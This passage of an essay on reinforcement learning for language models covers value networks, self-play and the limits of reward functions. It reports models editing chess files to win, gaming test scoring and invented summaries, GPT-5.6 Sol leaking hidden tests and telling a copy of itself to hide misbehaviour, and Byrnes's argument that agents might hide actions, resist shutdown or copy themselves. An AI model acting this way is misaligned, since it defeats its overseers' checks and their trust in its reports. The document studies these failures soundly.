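*Le Critique* (2026) gives the value network information that the policy doesn't have, such as a reference solution or the results of other attempts at the same question. If the correct answer is 42, a value network with access to that answer can lower its estimate as soon as the text settles on 41. This is legitimate because only training uses the value network. But a value network that needs the solution can't guide a search on a new problem, which was the value network's main purpose in AlphaZero.

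The largest test so far is in *S3AC* (October 2026). Its value-based method beat a version of GRPO on all seven benchmarks with a model of 35 billion weights, and on all five with a model of 397 billion. Both methods still sampled groups of answers. Value networks are therefore competitive again in research, but *S3AC* notes that methods without them remain widely used, citing 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Kimi, Xiaomi and the Intern-S2 team. Developers that don't publish their methods may do something else.

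### Where tree search is used now

Tree search is optional for language models, whereas AlphaZero depended on it. Some systems use it when answering. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes one of these, rStar, which preceded rStar-Math and needs no trained value network. One small model searches for solutions, and a second one receives part of a solution and completes the rest. If the two agree, the system treats the solution as more reliable, although both models can reach the same wrong answer.

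Other systems search only during training. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds Monte Carlo tree search to reinforcement learning with checked answers, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The tree gives each step a value, so steps in the same answer can receive different advantages. To choose where to continue, the program compares unfinished branches across the whole tree instead of starting from the root each time.

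*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses MuZero as a teacher for a language model. MuZero agents first learn to play board games. For each decision, a program then describes in ordinary language the chosen move, the main alternatives and what would follow from each. The program replays every line of play in the real game, so the text contains no errors from MuZero's learned model. Visit counts and values determine which lines of play to include but don't appear in the text, so the language model learns only from the written comparison of moves.

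### Self-play without a board

A mathematics problem has no opponent, so self-play for language models has to create one. Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), gives one model two roles. As proposer it writes short programming problems, and as solver it tries to answer them. Running the code gives the correct answer, so nobody has to supply any problems or solutions. The solver earns a reward for being right. If $\bar{r}$ is the solver's average success rate on a problem, the proposer's reward is

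$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right one time in four, and nothing for an impossible problem. It therefore does best with problems that the solver can sometimes solve, which makes it only partly an opponent. Its problems can get harder as the solver improves, much as AlphaZero's opponent gets stronger as AlphaZero improves. The proposer is limited to problems that running code can check.

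SPIRAL, by Liu and colleagues (2025), is closer to AlphaZero. A language model plays text-based games against itself, and the rules decide the winner. The games are zero-sum, so one side's reward is the negative of the other's. According to *Stratagem* (2026), SPIRAL showed that rewards from such games can improve a model's reasoning outside them.

AlphaZero only had to be good at the game it practised, but here the game is a means of improving something else, which the reward doesn't measure. A model can win more often by learning a trick that works only in that game. *Stratagem* argues that ordinary self-play tends to teach such tricks because the only signal is who won. *GameSmith* (2026) trains on synthesised games, and more variety should make any one trick less useful. *Stratagem* instead gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks general enough to apply elsewhere.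 This requires judging the reasoning as well as the result, so the rules of the game no longer supply the whole training signal.

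## Which features of games are missing from open-ended tasks?

Slides from a 2022 reinforcement learning course at McGill University describe Go as a game of about 200 moves, with about 200 options for each, and call its task "clear and specific". Few tasks outside games are this clear and specific. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton acknowledge that agents such as AlphaZero never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards.

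One of their examples of an open-ended task is helping a person get fit. Compared with Go, it lacks almost everything that AlphaZero relies on:

| | Go | Helping someone get fit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | A fixed list for every position | Any message, purchase or computer command |
| Scoring rule | Covers every finished game | A few measurements, such as heart rate and sleep |
| End | Both players pass | None |
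| Opponent | A copy of the agent, always equally strong | None |
| Success | A win or a loss | Health, enjoyment, injuries, time and cost |

Many practical tasks have some features of games but lack others. Software, for example, often comes with automatic tests, so most of the evidence on missing features comes from AI systems that write code or operate a computer.

### A list of legal moves

AlphaZero can't make an illegal chess move, but a language model that plays chess by operating a computer may have much more freedom. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer, edited the game's files in a substantial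 fraction of trials instead of losing. The ordinary models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after a hint that normal play wouldn't succeed.

The rules of chess limit how the pieces move, but these models acted by giving commands to a computer, and changing a file is an ordinary command. An engineer could prevent this by accepting only legal chess moves from the model. This works because a chess player never needs to do anything else. An agent that repairs software has to change files, and nobody can list in advance which changes are legitimate.

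Developers can also state the limits in words, but written instructions work only as far as the model follows them, whereas AlphaZero's program allows only legal moves. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that explicitly telling models not to exploit a particular feature of a task made them do it much less often, but some still did.

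### A complete scoring rule

Under the rules of chess, checkmate wins the game, so nobody has to judge whether it was a genuine solution. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, had to make this kind of judgement in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model completes tasks half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The evaluation used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol often got a good score without doing the task as intended. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the contents of the secret tests.

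The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, and based this partly on other benchmark scores that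 OpenAI had supplied.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Someone has to apply this definition to each attempt, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

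Nishimura-Gasparian's team looked for similar behaviour outside programming. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something that neither its developers nor its users intended:

- A customer service agent has to send every customer a link for rating its work. It can raise its average rating by not sending the link to angry ones.
- A sales agent can't reach its quota from the valid sales in its emails, but it can record an invalid one.
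- A data entry agent has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing. An automatic check looks only at whether each summary exists and has the right format, so an invented summary passes.

All the leading models in the study exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

To find out whether reinforcement learning contributes to this, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models before and after training to reason. All four exploited the scoring more after training, by between 32% and 170%. (An increase of 170% would turn a rate of 10% into 27%.) The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. This difference may be because all four had trained on mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks.

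Some of the increase may reflect ability rather than inclination to cheat, because the earlier models had trouble making any progress in the more complicated settings. The team also designed some settings to make cheating easy, so the rates don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use. But the rate rose in all four pairs, as we would expect from CoastRunners, because an agent that gets better at earning reward also gets better at earning it in ways its designers overlooked.

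### A definite end

A chess player in a hopeless position can resign, but some open-ended tasks offer no honest way to stop. In one of the coding settings, a test expects the wrong output, so only an incorrect program can pass every test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let the models enter a command to give up if they couldn't solve the problem or noticed a mistake. With this option, the models exploited the faulty test much less, but still did so sometimes. The lack of a way to give up had therefore caused some of the exploitation.

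Other tasks never finish. Silver and Sutton note that language models have mostly trained on short exchanges, while a person may pursue better health or a new language for years. They want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience instead of separate episodes. Such an agent would not have a final result to correct its values, as AlphaZero does, so it would depend more heavily on bootstrapping. Silver and Sutton say the field needs new ways to estimate values from long, unfinished sequences.

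Results would also arrive slowly. AlphaZero learned chess from millions of finished games, but a person following a six-month fitness plan provides two results a year. Measurements during the plan can give earlier feedback, as points do in Atari, but both can reward the wrong thing.

Without an end, it may even be unclear which of two plans is better. Suppose plan A earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on forever, while plan B earns 0, 1, −1, 1 and so on. Their running totals are:

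| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither plan stays ahead, and there is no last step at which to compare them. Discounting later points makes it possible to rank them. With a discount of 0.9, A has a return of about 0.53 and B about 0.47, but A's return is higher only because its points come one step earlier. In chess the discount can be 1 because the game ends, but in an endless task the designer's choice of discount becomes part of the goal.

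### An opponent who keeps the task hard

In self-play, AlphaZero always faces an opponent of its own strength. A fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as the agent improves, so a good agent outgrows it. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than about a day, so its highest time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 270 hours, is far beyond the range METR considers reliable.

Problems that have become too easy also hinder training, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from questions it always answers correctly. More generally, Silver and Sutton predict that a strong agent will quickly outstrip any fixed procedure for generating training data, and that only data from its own experience will keep improving as it does. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. But AlphaProof still relied on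 problems that people had written and on Lean to check its proofs. Self-play for language models can supply new problems, as long as something can check the answers.

An opponent also punishes bad habits. If one side in self-play discovers a trick that works only against a weak reply, the other side can learn a better reply, and the trick stops working. A loophole in a set of software tests earns the agent reward every time until a person notices and closes it. The people who maintain the tests therefore do part of the opponent's job, but they don't automatically improve when the agent does.

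### One number that settles success

Even when each aspect of a task is measurable, someone has to combine the measurements. A recent example comes from language models that search for documents before answering a question. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains such agents with a reward that includes both the quality of the answer and progress in finding the right documents:

$$\text{reward} = \text{answer score} + 0.25 \times \text{retrieval progress}$$

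Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.25, a perfect answer always ranks above a completely wrong one, whatever the agent retrieved. But retrieval progress can change the order of answers in between. An answer that scores 0.8 with no retrieval progress gets a total of 0.8, while one that scores 0.6 with full progress gets 0.85.

The reward for finding documents needs some weight, because otherwise a group of answers with equal scores would teach the agent nothing, but a very large weight would reward the agent more for finding documents than for answering. Before choosing 0.25, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each one reversed the order of two answers. KataGo's designer faced a similar choice when he added a small reward for points.

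A search agent has only two quantities to balance. A household robot might also have to avoid scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, and Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that it is hard to assign a meaningful penalty to either. This difficulty raises the theoretical question of whether a suitable reward exists for every goal.

### Tasks that no reward can express

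Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives. Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume this, and also that the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Abel and colleagues tested this stronger version. They imagined a designer who knows exactly which behaviour she wants and must convey it through a reward function. She might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of actions. For each kind of task, they proved that there are cases no Markov reward can express.

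Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms regardless of its actions. Each room has a red button and a green button, and the agent presses one on every visit. Its task is to press red in one room and green in the other, and both ways of doing this are equally good.

Let $L_r$ be the total discounted reward from always pressing red in the left room, and define $L_g$, $R_r$ and $R_g$ similarly. The agent has four policies that never vary their choice in a room:

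| Left room | Right room | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Yes | $L_r + R_g$ |
| Green | Red | Yes | $L_g + R_r$ |
| Red | Red | No | $L_r + R_r$ |
| Green | Green | No | $L_g + R_g$ |

The first two values have the same sum as the last two. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, $M$, that sum is $2M$. Neither unacceptable policy can have a value above $M$, so both must have a value of exactly $M$. Therefore, any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal.

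A designer who accepts either solution can avoid the problem by rewarding only one of them, say red on the left and green on the right. She can also add the last button the agent pressed to the state and give 1 point for pressing the other colour. The proof therefore applies only to rewards that ignore history, and it matters most when the designer needs to preserve every acceptable choice.

Abel's team tested how common such tasks are by generating random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of these sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The team also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure if not.

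Another of their theorems, which matters more for open-ended tasks, shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to write a reward that conveys the task. This problem never arises in chess, because the board is always the same.

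### The conditions for a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for a reward to express them. They start with preferences between histories, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theory of rational choice:

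1. **Completeness.** The person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
4. **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

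Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function $u$, which gives each history a number, and the better gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility. This is nearly enough for a reward. After a history $h$, the designer can reward the next event $t$ with the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

If each reward is the change in the utility of the history so far, the intermediate terms cancel when the agent adds the rewards up, as in potential-based shaping. The total is the utility of the whole history minus that of an empty history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to calculate it.

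A fifth condition removes this dependence. If the same event $t$ comes before two possible futures, A and B, it may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse it:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a matching Markov reward, with a discount $\gamma(t)$ that may differ between events, if and only if they meet all five conditions. The two-button task fails the fifth condition because the agent should press green after red and red after green, so changing the first press reverses which future is better.

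Other goals fail the independence condition. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise its income, provided that its batteries don't lose charge on average. It considers three ways of running the taxis:

| | Income | Change in charge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 8 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 4 |
| Half A, half C | 2.5 | 2 |
| Half B, half C | 4 | 1 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When it mixes each with C, both mixtures stay within the limit, so it prefers the one with B, which earns more. Independence requires it to prefer the mixture with A, so no single reward can represent this goal in every situation, though the goal seems reasonable. One could reply that the company doesn't really value staying above zero as such and should instead put a price on each unit of charge. Whether that corrects the goal or changes it depends on where the limit came from, since a legal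 limit doesn't have a price in this sense.

A goal can also involve risk. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 but varies. If it chooses the opposite of the number it received, its total is always 1. An agent with a strong enough dislike of variation should choose the opposite, which requires it to remember the first number. Adding that number to the state meets this requirement. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of goals as especially interesting tests of what rewards can express: goals that involve risk, goals with several objectives, and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

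The theorem of Bowling's team therefore supports the reward hypothesis for a large class of goals and identifies exactly which goals fall outside it. Writing a reward can still be hard. The team gives an efficient way to construct one from preferences that meet the conditions, but someone has to supply those preferences. In Go the rules supply them, whereas nobody has a complete ranking of everything that might happen while an assistant helps them get fit.

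### Is one reward enough?

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, makes a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis. It proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. McGill University slides on the paper describe it as a thought experiment and give examples such as a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. To keep a real kitchen clean, a robot would need to see, move, plan and perhaps talk to the people who use it. A simple goal in a complicated environment may therefore require many abilities, which an agent would have to acquire to pursue the goal well enough.

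Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied to *Reward is enough* in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They objected to the assumption that the reward must be a single number (a scalar), and favoured agents that keep several objectives separate. *Reward is enough* had anticipated part of this objection by saying that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

Weighted combinations have a limitation that is easy to check. Suppose three routes have the following scores for safety and speed:

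| Route | Safety | Speed | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If safety has weight $w$ and speed $1-w$, the routes score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weight selects the balanced route, even if it is the only one a passenger would accept. Rewarding the lower of the two scores does select it. That reward is still a single number, so the example doesn't refute *Reward is enough*. But if safety and speed add up over a long journey, the agent has to remember both totals to know what the next step is worth, so the reward again depends on history.

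If a network predicts safety and speed separately, its users can also change the balance between them without retraining it from scratch, as with Schmidt's game-playing program. But an agent still has to choose one action, so a formula or a person must combine the objectives.

### Rewards from the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* is partly an attempt to supply the scoring rule that open-ended tasks lack. Silver and Sutton distinguish two ways people can provide rewards. An expert can read a cake recipe and judge whether it looks good, or somebody can bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. They call the second reward grounded because it measures what happened. An agent that trains only on experts' prior judgements can't discover ideas that the experts undervalue, whereas AlphaZero could find moves that no expert would have recommended.

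The world offers many grounded measurements, such as exam results, energy use, profits and heart rates. A single one of them would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines them to suit the user. In the simplest version it would be

$$r = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \cdots + w_n g_n$$

where each $g$ is a measurement and each $w$ a weight. If a user asks to get fitter, the weights might favour heart rate, sleep and steps taken. For someone learning Spanish, they would favour exam results. A neural network would choose the weights, or a more complicated combination, from the user's request. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

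This gives two levels of learning. At the lower level, the agent maximises the current reward, which it can measure constantly. At the upper level, the system uses occasional feedback from the user to change the reward so that it leads to greater satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can direct a great deal of independent learning. The agent would also learn a model of the world, including rewards, and use it to plan. A health assistant might predict how suggesting a gym would change a user's sleep over the following weeks, much as MuZero predicts the points that follow a move.

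They regard the upper level as a safety feature too. If an agent starts pursuing a bad reward, people's distress can change the reward before much harm is done. They compare this to people revising the targets they set for each other when someone exploits them, and admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

The chapter is a proposal and reports no experiments. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to the article *Era of Experience* (2026).

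### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI alignment, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI may resemble MuZero more than today's language models. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the rewards they propose wouldn't make AI pursue the goals its designers intend.

His first argument is that a capable agent could exploit any of the rewards they mention. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a machine that shakes it. If the reward depends on a Spanish exam in five years, the agent could bribe the examiner. An agent rewarded for its user's satisfaction could pressure the user into giving good reports. These exploits would be equivalent to the one in CoastRunners' lagoon, except that here the agent could also interfere with people.

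Byrnes thinks adjusting the weights doesn't help if every possible setting leads to bad behaviour. He imagines a system that chooses weights for 100 measurements and compares the options to a 100-dimensional snake pit. He also says the original description is vague and that he may have misread it.

Silver and Sutton can answer that the reward doesn't have to be right in advance, because people can correct it when they see a problem. Byrnes accepts that this works now, when researchers train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like it. He expects the method to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. If the correction would stop the agent from reaching its current goal, the agent has a reason to hide what it is doing or to make itself hard to switch off.

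The learned value adds another difficulty, because the true reward can correct it only after the agent has carried out a plan. That is soon enough for a bad chess move, but it would be too late if the agent planned to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward.

One possible remedy is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, so that the agent gains nothing from elaborate schemes. Byrnes thinks this might reduce the danger, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Another is to describe the goal in ordinary language and let a language model judge the results. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes stresses that reward functions are written in code, not natural language. A learned judge weakens that contrast, since the code can call a language model to judge whether the user would approve. But the agent can then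 look for answers that the judge wrongly rates highly, and DeepSeek found its policy doing this with a process reward model.

Byrnes's strongest claim is that nobody yet has a reward function that would give a highly capable agent of this kind good aims, though he thinks one probably exists. His examples are thought experiments about agents far more capable than any that existed when he wrote, so experiments on current systems can test only parts of the argument.

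Byrnes made one of his more optimistic predictions in a comment on his essay. He guessed that the dishonesty of o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, was a minor training problem that companies would fix very soon without any new ideas. More than a year later, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard software. Ordinary corrections had therefore not solved the problem by mid-2026, even for a model whose cheating was fairly easy to see.

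METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was visible, because a developer that catches obvious cheating would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to cheat much less, since training might only have taught it to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.
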